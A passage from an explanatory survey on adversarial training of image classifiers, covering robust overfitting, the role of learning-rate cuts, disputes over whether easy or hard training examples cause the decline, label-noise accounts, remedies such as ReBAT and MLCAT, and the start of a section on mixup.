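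Random crops and flips make perturbations harder to reuse, because a perturbation made for one crop won't line up with the next. ATTA maps each perturbation back to its place on the original image before saving it. Without this step, robust accuracy was only 42.55%.

The parameters change so much in the first epochs that old perturbations soon become useless. ATTA discards its saved perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10 to limit the damage. Early on, a fresh attack can still flip most of the images with different perturbations, so the failure of an old perturbation doesn't necessarily mean that the image has become guarded.

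### Larger images and text

We can't tell from Zheng and colleagues' ImageNet results whether the share falls as far on a much larger and more varied dataset, because their paper doesn't report how many training images were still attackable. They trained a ResNet-50 for 20 epochs with a limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. It classified 60.70% of unaltered evaluation images correctly, and 43.51% after PGD with 100 steps. Its robust error was therefore about 56%, including 39 points of mistakes it made without any attack. Robust error can be much lower on training images, but many of them may well have still been attackable after 20 epochs.

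An attack on a text classifier has to replace words or characters, because it can't shift a word by 8/255 as it can a pixel. The attack in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) replaces words with synonyms. It picks the word that matters most to the correct prediction, then the synonym that moves the network's internal representation furthest towards the decision boundary. It repeats this until the prediction changes or it reaches its replacement limit. In one news item, changing just "killer" to "slayer" changed the predicted topic from world news to sport.

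Before adversarial training, the attack flipped 96% to 99% of the film reviews and 86% to 87% of the news items that the networks had classified correctly. Including the texts that the networks misclassified before the attack, the attackable share was about 97% to 99% for the reviews and 88% for the news. These figures are for test texts, so they aren't directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 training curve.

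Meng and Wattenhofer then continued training these networks, generating new adversarial texts in every epoch and adding the successful ones to the training set. The attack's success rate gradually fell, as it does for images. The fraction of words that successful attacks needed to replace rose at first, then fell after some epochs. Meng and Wattenhofer suggest that the networks first learned to resist attacks that needed many replacements, leaving the texts that an attack could flip by changing a few words.

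## What a falling share says about robustness on new data

A network can become easier to fool on new images even while its attackable share keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this on every dataset they tried and named it robust overfitting.

### Robust overfitting

In their main experiment, they trained a Wide ResNet, which has many more parameters than ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The attack was PGD-10 with a step size of 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1, and they divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

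Shortly after the first cut, the attack fooled the network on 43.2% of the test images, the lowest robust test error of the run. The error then climbed to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs, or about 820 more errors on the 10,000 test images. Meanwhile, the robust training error kept falling, though Rice and colleagues plotted it without listing its values.

The error on unaltered test images fell only slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. The test images that the network got wrong only under attack therefore grew from about 29% to 38% of the test set. Someone tracking only ordinary accuracy and the attackable share would have seen both improve.

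The same thing happened on three other datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten:

| Dataset | Limit | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet result needs more caution. Rice and colleagues continued training a published network instead of starting from scratch, and its robust error swung widely between epochs. Its error on unaltered images also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so more than half of the increase in robust error came from images that the network got wrong without an attack.

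The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. For a variant of ResNet-18, this gave 46.9% robust test error, compared with 46.7% when they chose the checkpoint using the test set. Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of newer methods. TRADES had a published robust test error of 43.4%, while standard adversarial training with the same architecture reached 42.3% under the same attack at its best checkpoint.

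Running a stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting. It doesn't reveal robust overfitting, because the network does resist the attack on those images, so detecting it requires images the network hasn't trained on.

### Testing the correlation

When the attackable share dropped after the learning-rate cut, robust test accuracy began to fall. Chen and colleagues called this a "strong correlation" between the share and robustness and took it as a reason to supply more attackable data.

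But the share was already falling during the first 30 epochs, while test accuracy was rising. The two fell together only after the cut. The claim makes more sense as one about the share's level, with robustness improving while the share is high and declining once it is low. One run with one turning point is weak evidence for that, because anything else that changed around epoch 30 would explain the turn just as well.

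Cutting the learning rate during training is a likely cause of the decline in robust accuracy on test images. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without a cut. Without one, robust accuracy levelled off on the training images and didn't decline on the test images. When they moved the cut to a different epoch, the decline moved with it. They also divided the rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20, and larger cuts led to larger declines.

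This is good evidence that the cut caused the decline in those runs. The cut also lowered the share, so the two curves would move together even if neither affected the other.

Overfitting can begin without a sudden cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, Rice and colleagues started with a rate of 0.01, and robust test error began to rise before they lowered it. They suggest that the rate was already low enough for overfitting to begin. On CIFAR-10 they tried schedules that lower the rate gradually, and the networks still overfitted, though more smoothly. Overfitting probably depends on how low the rate gets, at least for a given dataset and network.

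The cut in the learning rate also produces the network with the lowest robust test error of the run. With the ResNet-18 variant, that error was 46.7% when the rate dropped to 0.01, but 49.3% when it dropped only to 0.05. So a steep fall in the share of attackable examples can coincide with a quick improvement in robustness on new images, before that robustness starts to decline. This weakens the case that a low share is harmful in itself.

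Comparing different networks doesn't support the correlation either. Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many widths, and at each width the best checkpoint had a higher robust training error than the final one, as Chen and colleagues would expect. However, doubling the width of the main network lowered its final robust test error from 51.4% to 48.8%. The wider network probably had a lower attackable share too, since it had more parameters to fit the attacked training images.

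They also tried penalising large weights, which restricts what a network can learn. Strong penalties made robust training error and robust test error almost identical, but the final test error was worse, even though many training examples were still attackable.

### The generalisation gap

A low share looks more damaging beside the robust generalisation gap, which is robust test error minus robust training error. The attackable share $A$ is the robust training error, so the gap is

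$$G = E_{\text{test}} - A.$$

If the test error stays the same, every point that the share loses adds a point to the gap. Three hypothetical networks show what this does to comparisons:

| Network | Robust test error | Attackable share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54.5% | 40% | 14.5 points |
| B | 54.5% | 15% | 39.5 points |
| C | 50.0% | 5% | 45.0 points |

Networks A and B are equally robust on new images, since an attack fools each of them on 5,450 of 10,000. B's gap is 25 points larger than A's only because B does better on its training images. C is the best choice of the three even though it has the largest gap.

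The subtraction can also create an impressive correlation from nothing. Suppose that test error and the share vary independently across many networks, with standard deviations $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_A$. The correlation between the gap and the share is then

$$-\frac{\sigma_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_A^2}}.$$

If the share varies three times as much as the test error, this comes to about −0.95, even though the share doesn't help predict test error in this example.

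Chen and colleagues' claim is about test accuracy, so the algebra doesn't refute it. But the algebra does mean that a widening gap isn't separate evidence that a low share is harmful. In Rice and colleagues' main run, the network lost 8.2 points on test images and gained some on training images. Both changes widened the gap, but only the loss on test images made the network less robust.

### Training as a game

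Wang and colleagues explain the decline by treating adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which adjusts the network, and an attacker, which alters the images. At a high learning rate, the two reach a balance in which the attacker keeps finding perturbations that the trainer can't fit, and robustness stays roughly level. A lower rate lets the trainer draw a finer decision boundary around individual images, and the attacker no longer keeps up.

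They explain the harm with non-robust features, an idea from 2019 work by Andrew Ilyas and others. These are patterns that help predict an image's class but are so faint that an attack can add or remove them. An attack on a photograph of a truck might add faint patterns typical of cars, so that the network classifies it as a car.

After the learning-rate cut, the network can memorise that a particular photograph of a truck is still a truck when an attack adds faint car patterns to it. The attack can then no longer flip that example, but the network has learned to treat some of those car patterns as evidence for "truck". An attacker who starts from a new photograph of a car can easily use those patterns to produce the wrong answer. Before the cut, the attacker had to add patterns from some other class.

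Wang and colleagues tested several consequences of this. In one test, they saved attacked training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and ran later versions of the network on them, from epoch 150 onwards. If the learning rate had not been cut, the later networks classified fewer than 25% of the images correctly. If it had been cut, they classified most of them correctly, which suggests that the lower rate had let the network memorize these particular perturbations.

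The most telling test compares errors between pairs of classes. If the network learns to associate car patterns with the label "truck", then the more training trucks it mistook for cars before the cut, the more test cars it should mistake for trucks afterwards. Across pairs of classes, the correlation between these two errors grew steadily after the cut, while runs without a cut showed almost none. A shortage of attackable examples gives no reason to expect this pattern.

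The account also suggests remedies, which either hold back the trainer or strengthen the attacker. Wang and colleagues raised the perturbation limit after the cut from 8/255 to 10/255, 12/255 or 16/255, and this reduced the decline, though 16/255 was too strong and harmed robustness. (The decline was also slight or absent when they trained at very small limits throughout.) Another method, ReBAT, makes a smaller cut and adds a penalty that keeps the network's predictions close to those of a running average of its past weights. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10:

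| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.51% | 42.31% |
| Running average of weights alone | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% |

The running average improved the best checkpoint but didn't prevent the decline, so the penalty and the smaller cut must account for most of ReBAT's stability. ReBAT ended with 81.91% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 84.67% for the standard method.

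These remedies are consistent with both the game account and a shortage of attackable examples. A stronger attack should help under either explanation, because it makes memorisation harder and also flips more training images. The results for pairs of classes favour memorisation, and so does the fall in test accuracy. If the network merely ran short of useful examples, test accuracy should stall. A drop of several points suggests that the network is learning something harmful, and on the game account it learns this through the same process that turns attackable images into guarded ones.

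### Why fitting the training images may not be enough

Even without a decline, robust test error stays far above robust training error. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) looked for a reason in expressive power, the range of functions a network of a given size can represent.

They studied problems with two classes and networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs. For $N$ training examples with $d$ input values each, a network with roughly $N \times d$ parameters can resist every permitted attack on the training set. This ignores logarithmic factors and assumes that examples from opposite classes are more than four times the perturbation limit apart. For a dataset with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, $N \times d$ is about 154 million, which is large but feasible.

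Low robust error on new data can require a network whose size grows exponentially with $d$, even for some problems where a plane separates the two classes perfectly and ordinary classification is easy.

Their proof uses a grid of positions, each with one point slightly above or slightly below a fixed height. Points above that height belong to one class and points below it to the other, and the choice at each position is arbitrary. Without an attacker, a classifier needs only the height. But the points lie so close to the dividing height that a small perturbation can push any of them across it. A robust classifier therefore can't use the height and must memorise the class at each position. An attack can't move a point as far as its neighbour's position, so a perfectly robust classifier exists.

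The number of positions grows exponentially with dimension. With ten along each side, a three-dimensional version of the problem has 100 and an 11-dimensional version has ten billion. A network could memorise the positions in its training set, bring its attackable share to zero, and still have learned nothing about the others. Li and colleagues prove that for some assignments of classes, every network below exponential size has a robust test error above a fixed positive level.

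Real photographs are much more orderly than an arbitrary grid. If the data lie on a surface with only $k$ intrinsic dimensions, the required size grows exponentially with $k$ instead of $d$. Handwritten digits have 784 pixels but perhaps about ten intrinsic dimensions, which would make the required size far smaller. Li and colleagues conjecture a link between their theorem and the test errors of real networks.

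Limited expressive power also can't explain why robustness gets worse during a run. The robust test error of Rice and colleagues' network rose from 43.2% to 51.4% while its number of parameters stayed the same, so the network could still represent the earlier, more robust function.

The amount of training data separately limits how well a network performs on new data. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some data distributions, the number of training examples needed to ensure good results on new data exceeds the size of the network needed to represent the distribution. A network may therefore be large enough to represent the distribution but have too few training examples to ensure good results on new data.

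### Explanations since 2025

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) gives the most detailed recent explanation of the decline. The explanation concerns features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help the network rule out birds and frogs, but they also raise a car's "truck" score. The training label gives all its weight to "car", so the loss penalises any score for "truck".

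Early in training, the benefit of recognising wheels outweighs this penalty. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on details that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. It then has less to fall back on when an attack on a new image disturbs those details.

The paper measures how strongly each internal feature contributes to a class's score on attacked test images, then compares the contributions between classes. A higher total means that the classes share more features. Over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the total rose and then fell:

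| Checkpoint | Feature sharing | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Best | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The fall in feature sharing after the best checkpoint fits the explanation, but sharing can't be the only factor, because the last network shared far fewer features than the network at epoch 10 and was still more robust. With softer labels, in which a teacher network spreads some of the probability over related classes, feature sharing barely fell between the best and last checkpoints. This supports the explanation, since softer labels are known to reduce robust overfitting. But they also discourage overconfident predictions in general, so the benefit may have another source.

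Yisen Wang co-wrote both this paper and the one on the game account. The two explanations are compatible, because the network could lose useful shared features while it memorises misleading faint ones.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* links robust overfitting to ordinary and catastrophic overfitting. It reports that in all three, the network suddenly becomes highly confident about certain training examples, and that a method that hinders this memorisation reduces all three. This explanation applies to more kinds of overfitting than the game account but makes less specific predictions, for instance about which pairs of classes the network will start to confuse.

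If any of these accounts is right, the damage to robustness on new data comes from how the network learned to classify the attacked images, and a low attackable share is mostly a by-product. Lowering the share in another way might then do no harm.

### Separating cause from correlation

A decisive experiment would change the attackable share while holding the learning rate, the attack and the amount of data fixed. Removing attackable images wouldn't isolate the share's effect, because it also shrinks the dataset. Strengthening the attack or adding new images wouldn't either, since both can affect robustness in other ways.

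One experiment would start from a network saved just before the learning-rate cut and a large reserve of labelled images that it was never trained on. Researchers would train three copies of the network at the reduced learning rate. In every epoch, they would replace 5,000 training images for two of the copies. One copy would get reserve images that PGD-10 can currently flip, and the other would get reserve images that it cannot. The third copy would keep the original training set.

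The two copies with replacements would train on the same number of new images, but one would have a much higher attackable share. To make the comparison fairer, all replacements should be images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, with the same mix of classes in both groups. Attackable images might still be less typical of their class, so the two groups would not match perfectly.

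If a shortage of attackable examples causes the decline, robust test accuracy should stay steady in the copy that receives them and fall in the other two. If memorisation causes it, both kinds of replacement should help about equally, because the network has less time to memorise any one image. The researchers would need to repeat the procedure from several starting networks, since a difference of a point or so could easily arise by chance.

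A less demanding check could use ordinary training runs with learning-rate cuts of different sizes. Researchers would record each run's robust test accuracy when its attackable share first falls to, say, 30%. Large, repeatable differences would show that the share alone doesn't determine robustness on new data. Similar accuracies would be harder to interpret, because the share might just be changing along with something else in the network.

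## Whether easy or hard examples cause the decline

After the learning-rate cut, the network starts to fit training images that the attack could previously flip, and its robustness on new images declines. Two studies of which training images cause this decline seem to conflict. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attribute it to images that the network finds easy, while Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attribute it to hard ones.

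Both studies sort images by their loss under attack. Cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so a loss of 1.5 means a probability of about 0.22.

### Removing images by their current loss

Yu and colleagues first varied the perturbation limit, training a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 at limits from 0 to 10/255 and testing each network against attacks of the same size. At small limits, robust accuracy on test images didn't decline, and most training images had small losses. At large limits, robust accuracy declined markedly, and some training images had small losses while others had large ones.

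Large-loss images might cause the decline, since they are common only where it occurs. Alternatively, small-loss images might cause it when the attack is strong, since a strong attack is supposed to produce large losses and hasn't done so on these images.

To find out, they fixed the limit at 8/255 and left some images out of training. The decline remained when they dropped large-loss images starting around epoch 100, just as the learning rate fell, but disappeared when they dropped small-loss images from the start of training. They got similar results on CIFAR-100, on SVHN and with a larger network.

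The experiment that dropped small-loss images doesn't show on its own that easy images cause the decline. Its algorithm compares losses with a threshold in every batch, so an image drops out while its loss is low and returns if its loss rises again. With a threshold of 1.5, an image stops contributing as soon as the network gives its correct class a probability above 0.22. The network then has little chance to fit any image closely, whether or not the image was easy from the start. If close fitting causes the decline, the decline would therefore disappear even if easy images played no special role.

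In a more informative experiment, Yu and colleagues separated images whose losses were already small before epoch 100 from images whose losses became small only afterwards. The second group caused most of the decline. They suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack becomes too weak on some images, and training on those weakened examples does harm.

An image with a small loss can still be attackable. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 and a wrong class 0.4, the image is attackable, but its loss is only 1.2. An image whose correct class gets 0.2 and every other class less is guarded, even though its loss is higher, at 1.6. Only a loss below 0.69 guarantees that an image is guarded, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. Dropping small-loss images therefore removes all the confidently guarded ones and some attackable ones.

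### Training on only easy or only hard images

Liu and colleagues measured difficulty over the whole of training. They trained a network for $M$ epochs, attacked every image in each epoch and averaged the losses:

$$\bar{L}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell\big(f_{\theta_i}(\tilde{x}^{(i)}),\, y\big).$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the network's parameters in epoch $i$, and $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ is the attacked image in that epoch. The difficulty of $x$ is its rank among the training images:

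$$d(x) = P\big(\bar{L}(x) > \bar{L}(z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(\bar{L}(x) = \bar{L}(z)\big),$$

where $z$ is a training image picked at random. An image with a higher average loss than 90% of the others has a difficulty of about 0.9. (The scores printed above the sample images in the paper run the other way, with the easiest close to 1.)

The ranking hardly depends on the network. An image's difficulty differed by less than 0.04 on average between a ResNet-18 and a much larger Wide ResNet, whereas two unrelated rankings would differ by more than 0.3. Liu and colleagues also ranked the images by how often the attack succeeded over the epochs, and this ranking had a correlation of about 0.95 with the ranking by difficulty. So a hard image, in their sense, is roughly one that stays attackable for much of the run. The hardest CIFAR-10 images tend to be unusual or ambiguous, and a few have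 the wrong label.

They then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each class, using PGD with a limit of 8/255. With 10,000 random images, robust test error fell and then rose, as usual. With the 10,000 easiest images, it didn't rise. With the 10,000 hardest, the network performed close to chance on attacked test images throughout, and neither longer training nor a different optimiser helped.

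A network with ordinary training learned something from the hardest images that carried over to new images. These images did damage only in training against a strong attack, and in further runs the damage grew as the limit increased.

Training only on the 10,000 strangest images doesn't show whether they harm a network that also sees the other 40,000. A network trained only on them might do badly because it never learns what a typical truck looks like. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained on the full set and tracked the losses of images grouped by difficulty. The losses of the easiest images fell first. Late in training, the losses of the hard images fell much faster than those of the easy ones, and robust test error rose at the same time. That fits their claim, but the learning-rate cut could have caused both changes.

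Removing the hard images also has a drawback. Liu and colleagues trained on the easiest 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 images and then on all 50,000, and the additional images still helped as long as training stopped early. The network can apparently learn something useful from hard images before they start to do harm.

### Why hard examples could be harmful in theory

Liu and colleagues support their experiments with theorems about simplified cases. In the linear case, two classes form pairs of clusters, and the closer pairs are harder to separate. Each example has more input values than there are training examples, so a linear classifier can separate the examples perfectly.

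They prove that adversarial training then converges on the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Only the hardest training points, those nearest the boundary, determine this direction. If the training points all come from one pair of clusters, robust error on the whole population is lower when that pair is easier. Intuitively, every point has the same amount of random noise, but the real difference between the classes is smaller in a hard pair, so more of what the classifier learns is noise. They also show that the disadvantage of training on hard points grows with the perturbation limit.

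For nonlinear models, they study the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate at which the model's output can change as its input changes. They prove a lower bound on this constant for models that fit their attacked training data well. The bound rises with the perturbation limit, with how closely the model fits the data, and with how unpredictable the labels are, which is their measure of difficulty here. When the training data include several levels of difficulty, easy examples determine the bound early in training and hard ones later.

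This is suggestive, but a steep function isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the Lipschitz constant describes only the steepest place, which may be far from any real photograph. Nobody can calculate the constant exactly for a network like ResNet-18, so Liu and colleagues estimated an upper bound. At a limit of 8/255, the bound was 39 times as large for the network trained on the hardest images as for the one trained on the easiest. At 2/255, it was 12 times as large.

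### Removing low-quality data

The best evidence against hard images came earlier, from Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*. They scored each training image by its learning stability, the fraction of epochs in which the network classified it correctly under attack:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[h_{\theta_t}(\tilde{x}^{(t)}) = y\big].$$

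An image's stability is the share of training it spent as a guarded example. The researchers averaged the stability rankings from ten runs and called the least stable images low-quality. Many of these images were ambiguous, but wrong labels could not explain all of them.

One experiment compared new networks trained after removing either the lowest-quality images or the same number of random ones. On CIFAR-10, removing the lowest-quality 30% or so eliminated robust overfitting. With TRADES, it took about 50%. Random removal usually did not eliminate the decline. This comparison controls for training set size and keeps most of the data, so it is more convincing than training on 10,000 extreme images.

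The removed images also contributed little to robustness. Discarding the worst 40% of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one percentage point at the best checkpoint, as did discarding the worst 60% of CIFAR-100.

That seems to clash with Liu and colleagues' finding that more data helped even when the extra images were hard. The attack used for testing may explain part of the difference. In the data-quality study, models trained on the full set scored about two points higher under PGD-10 than models trained without the worst 20%, but they did no better, and possibly worse, under AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues appear to have used PGD for their learning curves, so they may have overestimated how much the hard images helped.

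The benefit of removing the worst 20% of images also depends on the size of the network. It shrank as Dong and colleagues moved to deeper Wide ResNets, and for the largest network, removal reduced robustness. Larger networks may learn something useful from images that only hinder a smaller one. Removal also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because ordinary training benefits from hard examples.

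### Labels that no longer fit

An attack might make a photograph of a truck look slightly more like a car, but adversarial training still labels it "truck" with complete certainty. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021), by the same three researchers as the data-quality study, argues that this mismatch is a form of label noise and that it causes robust overfitting.

If people would call each attacked image of a truck something else 10% of the time, then about 10% of the labels are wrong by the paper's definition, because the training set still labels all of them "truck". Slight ambiguity in every image can therefore add up to a lot of label noise.

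The authors prove a lower bound on this noise. Its leading term is proportional to

$$\varepsilon\,(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the data quality, here the average probability that an unaltered image truly belongs to its labelled class. Other terms matter when the limit is large. Going from a limit of 2/255 and a quality of 0.98 to a limit of 8/255 and a quality of 0.90 makes the leading term 20 times as large, if nothing else changes. This would explain why Yu and colleagues saw no decline at small limits, and why it disappears when researchers remove ambiguous images.

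One experiment separated the effect of the perturbations from the rest of adversarial training. It used an adversarially trained network to alter 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, then kept the altered images fixed and gave a new network ordinary training on them. The new network overfitted badly with perturbations of 16/255, but not with the original images or with random noise of up to 80/255. So to cause overfitting, the changes have to alter what the image appears to show, not just change the pixels by a large amount.

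They also trained networks for far longer than usual at a fixed learning rate. For a fairly large Wide ResNet, robust test error fell, then rose, then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. For a medium-sized network it only fell and then rose, and for a small one it fell steadily. Ordinary training produces the same patterns when many labels are wrong, which is further indirect evidence for their explanation.

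Fitting wrong labels seems to harm robustness much more than ordinary accuracy. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), randomly changing more of the training labels made error under attack rise sharply, while error on unaltered test images rose much more slowly. In Rice and colleagues' main run, the network also lost robustness while its ordinary accuracy held steady.

To test how much an adversarially trained network can memorise, Dong, Xu and colleagues (*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, 2021) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a large Wide ResNet against PGD-10. Standard adversarial training failed to converge, but TRADES reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images.

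Random labels contain nothing that applies to new images, so this network should do no better than chance on a test set, even though almost none of its training images were attackable.

TRADES memorised random labels with the same architecture, so standard adversarial training didn't fail for lack of capacity. TRADES includes a loss on unaltered images, and for the first 25 epochs the network mainly memorised those. Standard adversarial training has to fit the attacked images from the start, and its gradients change too abruptly for it to make progress. It could memorise random labels too when the researchers began with the loss on unaltered images and gradually replaced it with the loss on attacked ones.

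They also attribute robust overfitting to labels. Some images naturally lie close to the decision boundary, and the network's predictions for them should be uncertain after an attack. Training with the usual labels instead pushes the network towards full confidence, which it can reach only by memorising the images. In their experiments, a penalty on overconfident predictions largely eliminated the decline.

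The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) concludes that memorisation probably isn't the original cause of adversarial examples, because earlier work traces vulnerability to non-robust features. Memorisation would instead explain why an adversarially trained network loses some of the robustness it had gained.

### What the remedies show

If easy images cause the decline, making them harder to fit should prevent it. Yu and colleagues do this with minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT). In each batch, they try to raise the loss of images below a loss threshold (1.5 for CIFAR-10) and leave the others alone.

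They tried two ways of raising the small losses. Loss scaling multiplies each small loss until it equals the threshold, so an image with a loss of 0.15 counts ten times as much. Weight perturbation temporarily shifts the network's weights to increase the loss on the small-loss images, then computes the training update at the shifted weights. The table also includes AWP, an older method that shifts the weights to increase the loss on all images. Every figure is accuracy for a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 test images.

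| Method | PGD-20, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.29% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| AWP | 55.54% | 49.94% | 49.69% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Loss scaling performs very well under PGD-20 but very poorly under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues knew that scaling losses can leave a network sensitive to attacks that rescale its output scores, and they included the method only to test their explanation. It nearly removed the decline, but the network's robust accuracy stayed at only 27% or 28%, so it had little room to fall.

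Weight perturbation also improved robustness on the other datasets. On SVHN, it raised the final AutoAttack accuracy from 40.36% to 49.76%. But this improvement is weak evidence that small-loss images are special, because AWP provides most of the benefit without singling them out. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, AWP is 7.6 points ahead of standard adversarial training, and MLCAT adds only another 0.6.

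Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach and made hard images count for less. They started from ATTA, the method that saves perturbations from one epoch to the next, and used a large Wide ResNet. One version weights each image by the probability that the network gives its correct class under attack. The other replaces most of the label with a running average of the network's own predictions, so an image that the network finds ambiguous gets an ambiguous label. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

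| Method | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| ATTA, published result | 44.48% |
| ATTA with reweighting | 46.15% |
| ATTA with adaptive labels | 51.17% |

Reweighting tests the claim more directly, and it gained only 1.7 points. Adaptive labels gained 6.7 points, but they soften the labels of all images to some extent and discourage overconfidence in general, so the larger gain may have little to do with how difficult the examples are.

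They also fine-tuned an already robust network for five epochs with extra images. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 55.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. Reweighting raised this to 56.41%, and adding a penalty that keeps predictions similar before and after the attack raised it to 56.99%. Both changes helped, though the gains are small.

Liu and colleagues argue that several older remedies work because they give hard images either a smaller perturbation limit or a softer label. As support, they cite the poor results of geometry-aware reweighting against stronger attacks. That method does the opposite, giving more weight to the images that an attack flips soonest.

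The two sides explain their reweighting schemes differently, but both schemes reduce the influence of low-$p$ images relative to high-$p$ ones. Under standard adversarial training, an image with $p = 0.2$ pushes up the score of its correct class 16 times as hard as one with $p = 0.95$. If the weights are treated as constants, Liu and colleagues' reweighting lowers this ratio to about 3.4. Loss scaling lowers it to about 0.55, so the image with $p = 0.95$ pushes harder than the one with $p = 0.2$.

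Both methods shift influence from hard images to easy ones, although one is meant to stop the network from fitting easy images and the other to stop it from fitting hard ones. Loss scaling goes much further and keeps raising scores that are already high, which may be why PGD overestimates the resulting robustness so badly. We can't tell which images cause the decline from whether these methods work.

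### Whether both studies blame the same images

The two findings may be compatible, because the studies use "easy" and "hard" differently. Yu and colleagues use an image's loss at the moment, and Liu and colleagues use its average over the whole run. Neither paper proposes the reconciliation that follows, so it is an inference from their results. Here are three made-up images in a 200-epoch run with a learning-rate cut at epoch 100:

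| Image | Loss before the cut | Loss after the cut | Average loss | Yu and colleagues, after the cut | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | small-loss | easy |
| B | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | small-loss | hard |
| C | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | large-loss | hard |

The studies agree about A and C but disagree about B, which the network failed to fit for half the run and then fitted quickly. Both studies could be right if images like B cause most of the decline.

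Several results suggest this. Yu and colleagues found that the decline came mainly from images whose losses became small after epoch 100. Liu and colleagues found that the losses of hard images fell fastest late in training. In the data-quality study, Dong and colleagues recorded the first epoch in which the network classified each image correctly under attack, and that epoch tended to be late for low-quality images. The suspected cause is the images that stop being attackable only after the cut.

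One result doesn't fit so well. B has a large loss just before the cut, so dropping large-loss images at that point should keep the network from fitting B and shrink the decline. Yu and colleagues did this, and the decline remained. They may have dropped mostly images like C, whose losses are so high that the network wouldn't have fitted them anyway. They may also have dropped too few, since the data-quality study had to remove about 30% of the images to stop the decline. Or B's loss may have fallen because the network was learning from similar images, which could have brought B back into training. It's hard to choose between these possibilities without knowing which images they dropped and for how long.

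A cleaner experiment would record every image's loss just before the cut and make the removals permanent. One copy of the network would continue training without the images with the largest losses, another without the same number of small-loss images, and a third without a random selection. If the reconciliation is right, only the first copy should avoid most of the decline. The researchers would have to remove enough images to include those like B, perhaps a third of the training set.

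Even if both studies describe the same images, their explanations of why these images are harmful differ. Yu and colleagues think the attack on them has become too weak, which implies that a stronger attack should help. If label noise is the cause, a stronger attack would make the labels even less appropriate, and softer labels should help instead. Researchers could test the two explanations by applying each treatment only to images that become guarded after the cut. Wang and colleagues reduced the decline by moderately raising the perturbation limit at that stage, which is some evidence for a stronger attack. But they raised it for every image, so the whole training set became harder to memorise.

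## Making new attackable examples by mixing old ones

If robustness suffers because too few training images are still attackable, one remedy is to make more of them. Chen and colleagues do this by blending pairs of images that the attack can still flip, which requires no new photographs. Their method, the guided interpolation framework, adapts mixup, an older technique that blends training images at random.

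### Ordinary mixup

Mixup, which *mixup* (2017) introduced for ordinary training, blends two images and their labels in the same proportions:

$$\bar{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \bar{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j.$$

Here a label is a list of probabilities, one for each class. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, mixing a truck photograph with a ship photograph gives an image that is 70% truck and 30% ship, with a label of 70% "truck" and 30% "ship". The weight $\lambda$ is drawn at random, usually from a beta distribution with a parameter $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 1, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. When $\alpha$ is close to 0, nearly all the weights are close to 0 or 1, so nearly every blend is almost a copy of one of its two originals.

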